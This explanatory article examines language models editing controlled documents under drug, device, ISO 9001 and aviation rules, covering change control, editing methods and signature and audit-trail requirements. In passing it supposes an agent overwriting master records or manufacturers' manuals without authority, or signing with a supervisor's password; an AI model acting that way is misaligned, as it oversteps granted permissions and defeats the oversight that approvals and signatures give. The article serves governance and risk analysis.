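# Language models as editors of controlled documents in regulated industries

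## How controlled documents are changed and how a language model edits

A controlled document is a procedure, specification, record template or manual that staff may use only in its approved version and change only through a set process. Drug factories, aircraft maintenance organisations and companies certified to the quality standard ISO 9001 rely on such documents. The process for changing them is called change control. Someone requests a change, other people assess, draft, review and approve it, and the organisation records each step.

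Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can draft such a change in seconds. People disagree about whether a model should be allowed to edit controlled documents, in which parts of the process, and under what conditions. They differ mostly on five questions: whether models make changes nobody requested, whether the same request must give the same result, whether human reviewers catch a model's errors, whether software can confine an edit to what was approved, and what the record of the change must contain.

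The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects other organisations' document control and must also control its own documents. Its *ORA Lab Manual Vol. II* (2023), written for the laboratories of its Office of Regulatory Affairs, illustrates daily document control. A controlled copy is an authorised copy of the latest issue, and the organisation tracks it so that users have only the current text. A printout from the document system is uncontrolled and is marked as such. Staff must check the system for the official version each time they use a document, and nobody may amend a document by hand.

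### Why an uncontrolled change is dangerous

In July 2014 a senior haematologist at the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia decided to change a leukaemia protocol to match a specialist group's recommendation to give the drug cytarabine twice a day on days 1, 3 and 5. The medical news site the limbic, citing a letter from the regulator of health practitioners, reported that the haematologist asked a secretary to amend the protocol and then missed an error in the amended text, which said once a day. The file went onto an intranet. A follow-up email to clinicians gave the right dose, but none of the recipients noticed that it differed from the protocol. A pharmacist at a second hospital noticed the discrepancy within days and asked a consultant, who replied that the protocol was correct.

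The incorrect wording stayed in the protocol for seven months, as the limbic later reported from the coroner's inquest, and ten patients received one dose a day instead of two. Four of them died. The deputy coroner could not say with certainty whether the error had shortened their lives, according to SBS's *SA coroner recommends chemo system changes*. An expert panel traced the underdosing to failures of clinical governance, and the health minister's statement in the Parliament of South Australia's *Chemotherapy Treatment Error* (2016) adds that the protocol was non-standard and required a committee's approval. The requested change was correct, but the secretary who typed it did not understand it and got one word wrong. A language model that edits a procedure is in much the same position as the secretary.

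Other accidents began with a deliberate change. At a uranium plant in Tokaimura, Japan, the operator modified its work procedure in November 1996 so that workers could dissolve uranium oxide in steel buckets. The regulators had not given permission, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission* (1999). By September 1999 the workers had departed even from the modified procedure and were pouring the solution straight into a tank whose shape was not designed to prevent a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction that followed lasted about 20 hours and gave three workers acute radiation syndrome.

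American Airlines, by contrast, had authority to write its own maintenance procedures. To save time on the DC-10, it devised a way to use a forklift to remove an engine together with its pylon, the strut that holds it to the wing. The airline evaluated the method and judged it safe. The US Federal Aviation Administration's accident history, *McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*, records the investigators' view that the evaluation was insufficient: the forklift could not move precisely enough for reinstallation, and it damaged a part that mechanics had just inspected. On 25 May 1979 an engine and pylon tore away during take-off from Chicago, and 273 people died. Changing the procedure safely required someone to work out how it would affect the aircraft, as well as the authority to make the change.

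### One change, from request to release

Suppose step 14 of a tablet maker's blending procedure sets a mixing time of 20 minutes. A production supervisor finds uneven samples in recent batches and asks to increase the mixing time to 30 minutes. Nothing else in the procedure should change. We will use this example throughout.

The supervisor is the requester and fills in a change request, a record of what will change, why, and what else the change affects. In the FDA's laboratories, any staff member may start one. The request goes to the requester's supervisor or the process owner, and then to the quality system manager, who runs the document system.

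The company assesses a proposed change before anyone drafts it. *How to Evaluate and Demonstrate the Effectiveness of a Pharmaceutical Quality System* (2021), guidance for inspectors of drug factories from PIC/S, an international scheme of medicines inspectorates, describes what a good assessment covers. The company considers the effects on other products, processes and sites, on other changes already under way, and on what it has told regulators. It grades the change by risk, often as critical, major or minor. A simple, low-risk change may need only an impact assessment, while a more serious one needs a formal study of what could go wrong. The company also decides in advance what evidence will show whether the change worked. For step 14, the batch record probably has a box for the mixing time, the training material may repeat the figure, and another procedure may refer to it.

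An author then drafts the new version from the approved version, which is the text now in force. The FDA laboratories want staff who know the process to do this. The author changes "20" to "30", raises the revision number and adds a line to the change history.

A subject expert reviews the draft for technical accuracy, conflict with other procedures and any training it calls for. Here the expert checks whether 30 minutes gives an even blend. *The Influence of Process Changes on Process Validation*, a trade summary of an FDA warning letter, describes a similar problem at a maker of drug ingredients. The firm altered its process to save production time, and some batches then failed their specification for mixing uniformity. It returned to the old process after eight months, then decided it could release the batches it had held back to customers. The FDA also criticised that decision.

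The quality approver then confirms that the document is accurate and fit for use, and signs it. In drug manufacturing the approver is the quality unit, which must by regulation approve or reject procedures and specifications. Last, a document controller releases the new version, archives the old one, removes paper copies from the shop floor and notifies the people affected. In the FDA's laboratories the quality system manager does this as well. Nobody may follow the new text before its release. PIC/S also has the company check later whether the change met its aim and whether it had unintended effects.

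The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance, which matters a good deal once a machine does the drafting. In the FDA's laboratories, the quality system manager alone may make, review and approve minor changes, such as corrections to grammar or formatting that don't alter the prescribed action. The step 14 change alters a single digit, but it is not minor by that definition because it changes what the operator does. Someone skimming a draft could easily mistake a change from "twice" to "once", or from 20 to 30, for a typographical detail.

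The approver also signs the whole document, including sentences that nobody meant to change. Approvers usually review the changes with a diff, a computed list of every difference between two versions of a text. For this change, the diff should show the line in step 14 with its old and new values. It should also show the revision number, date and change history, which the process requires the author to update, but any other difference is an unrequested change.

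### How a language model produces text

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a unit of text, such as a short word, part of a longer word, a few digits, or a punctuation mark. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. Picking the token is called sampling. Writing a page of a procedure takes several hundred of these rounds. Because sampling usually involves chance, the same request can produce different wording when it is repeated.

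The model regenerates even the sentences it leaves unchanged, with the original in its context, because no step in this loop copies text.

*How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026) divides editing into three parts: deciding where to make changes, generating the new content, and preserving everything else. The main ways of editing with a model differ mostly in how much they rely on the model to preserve the rest of the text.

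### Writing the whole document again

The simplest method is to give the model the procedure and the change request and ask for the full revised text. The new value in step 14 is one or two tokens among thousands, and the model must reproduce all the others exactly. If it copies each token correctly with probability *p*, independently of the rest, it copies *n* tokens without error with probability *pⁿ*. For 9,300 tokens, a 99 per cent chance of a perfect copy requires an error rate of about one token in a million.

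That sum is only a rough guide, because errors are not independent. Davineni (2026), in *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML*, had models change single values in configuration files for server software, nearly all of them in one file of about that length. A leading model, Claude Sonnet 5, got 405 of 415 whole-file rewrites right, and the ten failures fell on six of the 83 tasks, so some passages seem riskier than others. The smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash altered unrelated lines in almost every rewrite. Configuration files have stricter layout rules than procedures in plain English, so these error rates may not apply to procedures. The risk of unwanted changes still applies, because a model that rewrites a whole document has to reproduce every sentence, including those nobody wanted changed.

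Some of the damage a language model does when editing looks like improvement. *Reviser* (2026) compares two small models trained on the same data, one that rewrites a text in full and one that writes only the changed tokens. When asked to neutralise biased phrases in sentences, the rewriting model changed words it should have kept and scored worse than returning the input unchanged. It did better at correcting grammar, where freer rewriting helps. Controlled procedures often contain sentences that are clumsy on purpose, because someone negotiated the wording with an inspector or added a warning after an accident. A fluent rewrite may well remove that wording.

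Rewriting a whole file can also truncate it. Davineni's first run capped the model's output at 4,000 tokens, and the software cut off the end of every rewritten 9,300-token file without warning. A similar cut to a procedure might remove the cleaning steps.

### Proposing a patch

The model can instead output only the change, such as an instruction to replace "20 minutes" with "30 minutes" on a specific line. Ordinary software then applies this patch and leaves every other line as it was. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a similar format used by GitHub's coding assistant. Each change is anchored to specific lines, so one response can rename an item where the programmer is typing, at two later lines and in a related file. Patches are also short. In one set of 31 editing tasks in *Copy-as-Decode* (2026), full regeneration took an average of 695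 tokens, compared with 45 for a search-and-replace instruction.

A patch moves much of the risk from preserving the text to finding the right place in it. Suppose step 9 of the blending procedure also reads "mix for 20 minutes". A search-and-replace tool that acts on the first match will change step 9 instead of step 14. *Copy-as-Decode* records this failure in 11 of 97 cases, where the instructions came from the known correct answers, so a better model would not have helped. Line numbers avoid the ambiguity only if they are right. In Davineni's test, the model's line numbers were so often wrong that a strict patch tool rejected nearly every patch, while a tolerant tool applied 96 per cent of them and silently got about one in seven of those wrong.

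Controlled documents have an advantage here because the change request already names the place to edit. The diffusion study is relevant, though its models fill in masked gaps in a text and do not write from left to right. They could produce coordinated changes when the experimenters supplied the locations, but lost much of that ability when they had to predict the locations themselves. A request that names step 14 supplies one location but not that of the related box in the batch record.

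A patch can still contain lines nobody asked for, but they are few and easy to list. Some designs limit the model's role further. In Davineni's own system, the model specifies only the field and the new value, and fixed code makes the replacement. *PatchWrite* (2026), a tool for AI-drafted manuscripts, pairs a small edit with a mechanical check and restores the last good version if the check fails.

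### Acting as an agent with file tools

An agent is a language model run in a loop with software tools. The model outputs a command, such as searching a folder or editing a file, and the software carries it out and returns the result. The model then outputs its next command, and this repeats until the task is done. For the step 14 request, an agent could open the procedure, search the document library for other mentions of the mixing time, edit the batch record and write the change history. It may use patches for one file and rewrite another in full.

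An agent can now damage any file it has permission to write to, and its errors can build up from one step to the next. Laban, Schnabel and Neville found in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) that leading models of early 2026 corrupted about a quarter of document content on average over long runs of delegated editing. Restricting permissions is the obvious way to limit the damage. Davineni's agent can prepare a change for review, but the program gives it no way to put the change into force, so a person must do that.

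### Roles a model can take

A language model can be used for several quite different jobs in change control, and the rules for drugs, quality systems and aviation apply differently to each.

- It can find affected documents by searching the library for everything that depends on the mixing time. It alters no text in this role, and the error to fear is an omission, which leaves a batch record at 20 minutes while the procedure has moved to 30.
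- It can draft the new version, by any of the methods above.
- It can check a draft that a person or another model has written. A diff already lists every difference exactly, so a model is more useful for questions of meaning, such as whether 30 minutes contradicts a time limit elsewhere.
- It can summarise the changes for reviewers and for the change history. A summary leaves things out even when people write it. The FDA laboratories' entry for their own 2019 revision names several changes and then adds that "formatting and policy clarifications were made". A reviewer who reads only the summary will not see an unrequested change that the summary omits.
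- It could approve. Approval ends in a signature, by which an identified person takes responsibility for one exact version, and drug manufacturing rules give that decision to the quality unit.

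## What drug and device rules require of anyone who changes a document

The main rules for drugs and medical devices predate today's language models and do not mention them. The rules place duties on companies and the people who work for them, and those duties are the same whether an author types the new mixing time or has a model write it. A company that wants a model to edit step 14 has to work out which duties the model can carry out and which still need a person.

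The texts differ in legal force. The US rules are regulations, so a drug maker that breaks them breaks the law. The EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP) interprets a directive. It mostly uses "should" where the US rules use "shall", but inspectors still hold companies to it. ISO 13485 is a private standard for device makers' quality systems, but US regulation has made it binding.

### Who drafts, checks and approves under US drug rules

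Part 211 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the manufacturing rules for finished drugs. The duties below were in force on 16 June 2026, according to *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code.

Section 211.22(c) gives the quality unit power over procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. Mixing time affects how evenly the active ingredient spreads through the tablets, so the section covers step 14. The FDA relied on this section in a warning letter to Purolea, which had used AI to write such documents.

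Section 211.100(a) also involves the department that owns the process. The "appropriate organizational units" must draft, review and approve production procedures, including any changes, and the quality unit must also review and approve them. The change to step 14 therefore needs approval from both production and quality. Section 211.160(a) has a similar rule for laboratory specifications and test procedures. Neither section prohibits a department from using a tool to write the text, but the draft still has to be the department's own, which is hard to claim if nobody there has read it closely. Anyone who mixes for 30 minutes before the new version takes effect has to record and justify the deviation.

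A factory makes every batch of a product from a master production and control record, which contains the complete manufacturing instructions, including the mixing time. Under section 211.186(a), one person must prepare, date and sign the master record, and a second person must independently check, date and sign it. Each batch record includes a reproduction of the master record, so an error that both people miss is copied into every batch record.

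A model cannot take the place of either person. Part 211 allows machines to replace a person in some two-person checks. Under section 211.68(c), when automated equipment adds ingredients to a batch, calculates a yield or cleans a machine, only one person has to check that it did so properly. But this applies only to the operations the section lists, and preparing the master record is not one of them. A company could have a model compare the old and new masters as an extra check, but it would still need both signatures.

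Section 211.68(b) requires the company to control its computers so that only authorised personnel institute changes in master records or other records. A model is not personnel, so an agent with permission to overwrite the master record would be a problem even if its edits were good. The company must also check the system's input and output for accuracy, and base the amount of checking on the system's complexity and reliability. Language models are complex and people disagree about how reliably they edit, which is a reason to check every edit until the company has evidence to justify checking fewer.

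The rule on competence, section 211.25, applies to people and requires everyone engaged in making a drug to have the education, training and experience for their assigned functions. Someone who reviews a model's draft of step 14 needs to understand blending as well as they would if a colleague had written the draft.

### What Part 11 adds for electronic records

Part 11 of the same title applies when a company keeps legally required records in electronic form. It sets the conditions under which the FDA will trust electronic records as much as paper ones, and electronic signatures as much as handwritten ones (FDA, 2024). The key section, 11.10, had the same wording in the eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* on 5 June 2026. *21 CFR Part 11 did not change in 2026* (2026), an article by the software vendor Qualio, confirms that the rule was unchanged as of 20 August.

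Part 11 also allows an electronic signature on the master record, even though section 211.186 specifies a "full signature, handwritten". An electronic signature that meets Part 11 counts as a handwritten one unless a regulation that took effect on or after 20 August 1997 makes a specific exception. Section 211.186 dates from 1978 and contains no such exception.

**Validation (11.10(a)).** Validation is documented evidence that a system consistently does what it is meant to do. The evidence must cover accuracy, reliability, "consistent intended performance" and the ability to detect invalid or altered records. The tests for an ordinary document system are fairly obvious, such as checking that it refuses an unauthorised login. A company that adds a model must first define the intended performance. It can test "changes only the value named in the request" on a large set of sample edits, but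 it would struggle to test "improves the procedure". Part 11 doesn't define "consistent", so it is unclear whether two correct drafts in different words would count as consistent.

**Audit trail (11.10(e)).** The computer must generate a secure, time-stamped record of when operators create, modify or delete electronic records. A change must not obscure the earlier information, so both "20" and "30" must remain readable after the edit to step 14. Gabriel Buta, writing on the blog of ISPE, a society of pharmaceutical engineers, considers this one of the requirements companies most often fail to implement fully. He considers "secure" and "shall not obscure" the most important words in the requirement, but many companies only log who changed what and when, and assume that is enough.

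The trail must also record these actions "independently", so it has to come from the system that holds the document and cannot be a model's own summary of its edits.

Section 11.10 also requires the system to limit access to authorised individuals and to check their authority before they alter or sign a record. Where appropriate, the system must also enforce the order of steps, for example by blocking release of the blending procedure until the quality unit has signed. These requirements apply to closed systems, where the people responsible for the records control access. A model hosted by an outside provider may not meet that definition. If the company has to treat that part of the arrangement as an open system, it needs further measures, such as encryption.

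**Signatures (11.50, 11.70 and 11.100).** A signed electronic record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as authorship, review or approval. Someone who signs as the author of a model's draft takes responsibility for having written it. The system must link each signature to its record so that nobody can remove it or copy it to another record by ordinary means. If a model changed a sentence after the quality unit had signed, the signature would apply only to the earlier text, and the new version would be unapproved.

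Each electronic signature must be unique to one individual and may not be reused or reassigned to someone else. The organisation must verify that individual's identity before issuing it. The FDA defines an electronic signature as the legally binding equivalent of the individual's handwritten signature, so a model cannot have one. A model cannot use a person's signature either, because section 11.200 restricts a signature to its genuine owner. A supervisor who gave an agent a password to sign with would break that rule, even after reading and agreeing with every word.

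### The EU texts in force and the drafts that may replace them

Chapter 4 of the EU guide, on documentation, and Annex 11, on computer systems, deal with document changes. Both current versions date from 2011.

Under the European Commission's *Chapter 4* (2011), "appropriate and authorised persons" should approve, sign and date any document that contains instructions. Unlike the US rule, the chapter does not reserve this task for the quality unit. The document should have unambiguous content, a unique identifier and a defined effective date. Processing instructions should include critical parameters such as time and temperature. Documents should also agree with the marketing authorisation, the licence to sell the medicine. So before step 14 changes, someone has to check whether the company told regulators that it mixes for 20 minutes.

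Chapter 4 also says that procedures should be in an "imperative mandatory style", so an instruction should read "Mix for 30 minutes" rather than "the blend is typically mixed for around 30 minutes". A model that smooths prose could easily soften an instruction in this way. Under another rule in the chapter, producing working documents from a master should not introduce any error. That rule concerns copies for daily use, but a model that regenerates a whole procedure to change one number creates the same risk.

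The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011) states that a computer system that replaces a manual operation should not reduce product quality or quality assurance, or increase the overall risk of the process. To apply this test to drafting, a company would need to know how often its human authors make mistakes, which it may never have measured. Under *Annex 11*, the company should also have a formal agreement with any outside supplier that maintains or modifies the system or processes data for it. It should change the system, including its configuration, only by a defined procedure, which could be difficult if the provider of a hosted model updates it on its own schedule.

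Annex 11 is looser than Part 11 in one respect, because it lets a company decide, based on a risk assessment, whether to build an audit trail into a system. But when anyone changes or deletes GMP-relevant data, the company should document the reason, which section 11.10(e) of Part 11 does not require. Document systems should also record who enters, changes, confirms or deletes data, with the date and time.

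Chapter 4 and Annex 11 are both under revision. The Commission and PIC/S consulted on new drafts from 7 July to 7 October 2025, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The consultation also covered a new Annex 22 on AI, which would exclude language models from uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Chapter 4 has grown from 9 pages to 17 in the draft, according to a trade article, *EMA* (2025). The draft of Annex 11 would require companies to assess risk at every stage of a system's life and keep the system validated throughout, according to the consultancy PharmOut's *Annex 11 Computerised Systems in Consultation* (2025). Companies could use a proven alternative if it gave equal or better control.

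The European Medicines Agency's inspectors set the last quarter of 2026 as the target for all three documents, according to GMP Publishing's *EMA*. In April, *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reported from an industry conference that the review of comments on Chapter 4 was complete. The drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 but had yet to review them in detail. Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have issued a final version of Chapter 4 or Annex 11, so the 2011 texts still apply. Before relying on them, readers can check the Commission's page for EudraLex Volume 4, the collection that contains the GMP guide.

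### ALCOA+ and the record of one change

Inspectors and companies often sum up the qualities of a trustworthy record with the acronym ALCOA+. It does not appear in Part 11 or the 2011 Annex 11, but PharmOut lists it among the principles of the new draft. The letters stand for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, as TechnoLynx's *EU GMP Annex 11* (2026) spells out. The plus sign usually adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. For the change to step 14, they would mean the following:

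- **Attributable:** the history names the person who changed "20" to "30", and not a shared account called "production".
- **Legible:** an inspector can read the old value as well as the new one.
- **Contemporaneous:** the system logs the edit when it happens. Nobody reconstructs the log the week before an inspection.
- **Original:** the company keeps the file that the approver signed, or a verified true copy, and not a retyped version.
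- **Accurate:** if the history lists step 14 as the only step changed, no other step differs from the old version.
- **Complete:** a rejected draft that gave the time as 35 minutes stays in the record alongside the one that passed.
- **Consistent:** the dates run in the right order, with the request before the draft and the approval before the release.
- **Enduring:** the record survives when the company replaces its document software.
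- **Available:** an inspector who asks for the version in force last June gets it during the visit.

Using a language model puts some of the ALCOA+ principles at risk in ways that are easy to overlook. If an author works out the wording in a chat window and pastes only the result into the procedure, the earlier drafts may be lost when the window closes. ALCOA+ also applies only to the record, so a company could satisfy all nine principles and still accurately document a mixing time that ruins the blend.

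### Medical devices

The FDA's amended quality system rule, 21 CFR Part 820, requires US device makers to follow the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, which was previously voluntary for them. The amendments took effect on 2 February 2026, according to Sinclair (2026), who writes for Qualio. Part 11 also applies when device makers keep the required records electronically.

Clause 4.2.4, on document control, requires the organisation to review and approve a document before issue and approve it again after an update. The organisation must also identify the changes and the current revision, make the right version available where people work, and prevent the accidental use of obsolete ones. The function that approved the original must review and approve any change, unless the organisation designates another function with access to the relevant background information. The standard has no equivalent of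 the drug rules' quality unit.

An approver reviewing a change drafted by a model needs the test results or earlier decision behind the original text. A diff can show that a sterilisation time has gone from 20 minutes to 30, for example, but not why it was 20. A model could help by finding that evidence, but the approver must judge whether it still supports the instruction.

Clause 4.1.6 requires the organisation to validate software used in the quality system before first use and, as appropriate, after changes to the software or to how the organisation uses it. The effort should be in proportion to the risk. A model that only corrects heading styles would need much less evidence than one that drafts sterilisation instructions, and moving it from the first job to the second would be a reason to validate it again.

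The FDA also has guidance on assuring the quality of such software. Sinclair lists a February 2026 version that replaced one from September 2025. According to Qualio, the update formally brought cloud tools into scope. If so, a device maker that uses a hosted language model to edit its procedures should expect the guidance to apply.

### The duties of any editor

Seven duties recur across the drug and device rules, though not every text contains all of them. Software is well suited to duties that consist of recording, storing or blocking something. A person has to decide whether a change is right and answer for that decision. In the table, "Ch. 4" and "Annex 11" refer to the 2011 EU texts, and "ISO" refers to ISO 13485.

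| Duty | What the company must ensure | Main provisions | Tool or person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The record shows who changed or signed the text, and when | 11.50, 11.100; Annex 11, 12.4 | **Both.** A tool can record identities, but each signature must belong to one person |
| Authority | Only authorised people put changes into force | 211.68(b); 11.10(d) and (g) | **Both.** A tool can block everyone else, but a person must grant the authority and use it |
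| Competence | People have suitable education, training and experience, and the company has validated its software | 211.25; 11.10(a) and (i); ISO 4.1.6 | **Person.** Validation of a tool does not replace the competence of its user |
| Reason | The record explains why the text changed | Ch. 4, 4.9; Annex 11, 9 | **Both.** A tool can refuse a change without a reason, but a person must supply a true one |
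| Traceability | Old and new text both remain readable, with the time of each change | 11.10(e); Ch. 4, 4.9; ISO 4.2.4 | **Tool**, provided that the editor cannot alter the log |
| Approval | The right people approve the exact version, and a second person checks a drug's master record | 211.22(c), 211.100, 211.186; 11.70; Ch. 4, 4.3; ISO 4.2.4 | **Person.** A tool can prepare the comparison and lock the signed text |
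| Retention | US drug batch records last at least a year after the batch expires. EU batch records last a year after expiry or five years after certification, whichever is longer. A copy of an obsolete device document lasts at least the device's lifetime | 211.180; 11.10(c) and (e); Ch. 4, 4.10 to 4.12; ISO 4.2.4 | **Tool**, once a person has set the correct period |

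## What ISO 9001 and aviation manual rules require

Drug rules specify who must approve a change to a procedure, while ISO 9001 leaves most of that choice to the organisation. Aviation mechanics work largely from instructions that somebody else wrote, so a maintenance organisation has to establish whose text it is before deciding how to change it.

ISO 9001 is a private, voluntary standard. Companies adopt it largely because customers ask for it, and independent certification bodies audit them against it. More than a million organisations in 189 countries use it, according to *ISO 9001:2026*, an overview from ANSI, the US national standards body. On 16 September 2026, ISO (2026) announced a new edition that replaces the 2015 edition.

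### What ISO 9001 requires when a document changes

Suppose a paint maker is certified to ISO 9001 but not subject to drug rules. It has its own step 14 and also wants to increase a mixing time from 20 to 30 minutes. Three clauses of the standard are relevant.

Clause 7.5 of ISO 9001 governs "documented information", the standard's term for both documents and records. The final draft of the new edition, ISO's *Quality management systems* (2026), defines this as information that an organisation has to control and maintain, in any format and from any source, so a procedure drafted by a model counts. In the 2015 edition, clause 7.5 requires the organisation to identify each document suitably, for example by title, date or reference number, and to review and approve it for "suitability and adequacy". The organisation must make the document available where and when people need it, protect it from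 improper use and loss of integrity, and control changes to it, for example by version control. It must also protect records kept as evidence from unintended alterations. A model that tidied the wording of a completed production record, even to make it clearer, would breach that rule.

Clause 8.5.6 requires the organisation to review and control changes to production and services to the extent necessary to keep its products within requirements. The organisation must keep a record of the results of the review, the person who authorised the change and any action that followed. The paint maker's new mixing time falls under this clause as well as 7.5, while a corrected spelling mistake falls only under 7.5.

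Clause 6.3 covers changes to the quality management system itself. Having a language model draft procedures would normally count as such a change, because it alters how the company produces its documents and what its reviewers have to look for. The company must plan the change and consider its purpose, its possible consequences, the resources it needs and who will be responsible for what.

### How much ISO 9001 leaves to the organisation

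Like ISO 13485, ISO 9001 has no equivalent of the quality unit, so the paint maker could have its chief chemist approve mixing times and a team leader approve the cleaning rota. ISO 9001 doesn't require electronic signatures or a log of every edit. Since 2015 it hasn't required a written procedure for document control, though ISO 13485 still does.

A company could not let a model authorise a new mixing time, because clause 8.5.6 of ISO 9001 requires a record of the person who authorised the change. Clause 7.5 requires documents to be reviewed and approved but does not state who or what must do this, so a company might argue that software could approve a new layout for an internal telephone list. An auditor would probably ask for evidence that the software's approvals are sound.

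An organisation must also follow its own rules, and ISO 9001 requires it to keep documented information as evidence that its processes run as planned. If the paint maker's procedure requires a chemist to review every change to a mixing time, and a model's edit goes through without that review, the auditor can report a nonconformity. A company that wants to use a model should therefore first revise its document control procedure to state which documents the model may edit, who reviews the edits and what records the company keeps.

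### What the 2026 edition changed

The certification body DNV calls the changes to ISO 9001 moderate and smaller than those of 2015. DNV's *ISO 9001 revision* lists new requirements on quality culture and ethical behaviour, a clearer separation of risks from opportunities, much longer guidance in Annex A, and stronger requirements for planning changes.

The stronger clause 6.3 matters most for language models. According to *11 key changes to implement for ISO 9001:2026*, a guide from the training company Advisera, organisations must now also consider how they will communicate a change, monitor and evaluate its effectiveness, and review the results. They must consider whether the necessary information is available, as well as the resources. A company that introduces a model to draft documents would therefore need to decide in advance how to tell whether it works. One measure is the number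 of unrequested changes that reviewers find per hundred edits. The company would need the same figure for its human authors as a comparison.

Clauses 7.5 and 8.5.6 keep their numbers and subjects in the final draft, and neither ANSI nor DNV lists them among the main changes. But DNV mentions smaller amendments across clauses 4 to 10, so an organisation would need to compare the wording of the two editions to know whether its document control needs an update.

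The new edition contains no specific requirement on AI, as far as the accounts from standards bodies show. ISO does not mention AI in its short list of what is new, nor does ANSI in its description of the main changes. The closest reference in the final draft is a note to clause 6.1.3, which gives "leveraging emerging technologies" as one example of how to act on an opportunity. In *ISO 9001 Revision 2026*, DQS, a certification body whose experts sit on standards committees, describes the published edition as deliberately technology-neutral, with each organisation left to decide how it deals with AI. Even if Annex A discusses AI, it creates no requirement, because it only explains the clauses.

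Organisations have three years to move to the new edition, under a timetable set by Global ACI, the international body for accreditation (the checking of certification bodies). Global ACI took over this work from two older organisations on 1 January 2026, according to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*. Certificates to the 2015 edition stop being valid after 30 September 2029. In early December 2026, a company may hold a valid certificate to either edition, so anyone who relies on a supplier's certificate should check which one it names.

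### Who owns aircraft maintenance data

Under clause 7.5, an organisation must also identify and control the documents it needs from outside, such as a supplier's manual. For an aircraft maintenance organisation, those documents are often the most important. The US rules on them are in Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the European rules are in Part-145, an annex to Regulation (EU) No 1321/2014. The provisions below are as of 2025. Any later amendments are on the eCFR and the website of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

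The company that designs an aircraft writes its basic maintenance instructions. Section 25.1529 requires anyone who applies to certify a large aeroplane to prepare Instructions for Continued Airworthiness that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds acceptable. Appendix H to Part 25 lists what the instructions must contain, including how to inspect, service and troubleshoot the aeroplane, how to remove and replace parts, and data such as torque values. The applicant must also show the FAA how it will distribute later changes to the instructions.

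The airworthiness limitations section has a stronger status than the rest of these instructions. It sets mandatory replacement times and inspection intervals for critical structure. The manufacturer must keep it separate and clearly distinguishable, and the FAA approves it. A model asked to make a maintenance manual "easier to follow" might well merge these limits into the ordinary schedule, where a reader could mistake a legal limit for a recommendation.

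Section 43.13 requires anyone who maintains an aircraft to use the methods in the manufacturer's current maintenance manual or Instructions for Continued Airworthiness, or other methods acceptable to the FAA. Because the manual must be current, an outdated copy is a problem even if nobody has altered it. The option to use other methods gives the mechanic some freedom in how to do the work, but no right to alter the manufacturer's document.

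Airlines have more freedom to write their own procedures. Sections 121.133 and 121.135 require an airline to prepare its own manual and keep it current. The manual must contain what staff need to do their jobs with a high degree of safety, and must not conflict with the regulations. Under section 43.13(c), the methods in the airline's maintenance manual are generally an acceptable way to comply, so they can differ from the manufacturer's, as American Airlines' forklift method did.

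Sections 145.207 to 145.211 require a repair station, the FAA's term for a certified maintenance company, to keep its own current repair station manual and quality control manual. These describe, among other things, how the company is organised, inspects work and keeps its technical data up to date. They must also contain procedures for revising them and notifying the FAA of revisions. When the repair station works on an airline's aircraft, it also follows the relevant parts of the airline's maintenance manual.

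### Texts an organisation may rewrite and texts it may only report

The European rule most clearly separates reporting an error from correcting it. Under point 145.A.45(c), a maintenance organisation that finds an inaccurate, incomplete or ambiguous instruction in its maintenance data must record the problem and notify the author of the data. The organisation does not correct the manufacturer's text itself, even when the mistake is obvious.

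Point 145.A.45(d) allows a limited exception. The organisation may modify a maintenance instruction, which describes how to carry out a task, if it follows a procedure in its approved handbook. It must show that the new instruction gives an equal or better standard of maintenance, and must inform the type certificate holder, normally the manufacturer. The exception does not cover the engineering design of repairs and modifications.

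Under EASA's guidance, a mechanic should demonstrate the changed instruction in practice before the organisation approves it. The guidance allows such changes in only a few situations, such as when there is a more practical or efficient way to achieve the manufacturer's original intent. A language model could draft the changed wording and the notice to the manufacturer, but it could not show that the task works on a real aircraft.

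Point 145.A.45(e) covers work cards, which tell mechanics what to do on a particular job. The organisation writes the cards, but it must either transcribe the maintenance data onto them accurately or refer precisely to the task in the manual, so it has little freedom over the technical content.

| Text | Who writes it | What a maintenance organisation may do |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's maintenance manual | The manufacturer | Follow it and report errors to the manufacturer, as EASA requires |
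| Airworthiness limitations section | The manufacturer, with the regulator's approval | Follow it, unless the regulator has approved an alternative |
| Airline's maintenance manual | The airline | Follow it and report errors to the airline, which may revise it |
| Instruction modified under 145.A.45(d) | The maintenance organisation | Change how to do the task, after a demonstration, and inform the type certificate holder |
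| Work card under 145.A.45(e) | The maintenance organisation | Write the card, but copy the data accurately or refer to it precisely |
| Repair station and quality control manuals | The repair station | Revise them by its own procedure and notify the FAA |

These differences should determine which documents a model can edit. A document library may hold the manufacturer's manual, the airline's manual and the repair station's own procedures, and an agent searching for a torque value may not distinguish between them. If two of them differ and the agent edits one to match the other, it could make an unauthorised change to the manufacturer's data. The organisation can prevent this by giving the agent read-only access to any document the organisation did not write. If the agent finds an error in the manufacturer's manual, it should draft a report for a person to check and send.

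### What the FAA expects of an electronic manual

The FAA's Advisory Circular 120-78B, *Electronic Signatures, Electronic Recordkeeping, and Electronic Manuals*, dated 11 December 2024, provides guidance for airlines, repair stations and others that the FAA's Flight Standards Service oversees. It does not cover the signature, record and manual requirements for design and manufacturing, so it is not a guide to how manufacturers should write their manuals. The circular does not mention language models, but five of its provisions are directly relevant to machine editing.

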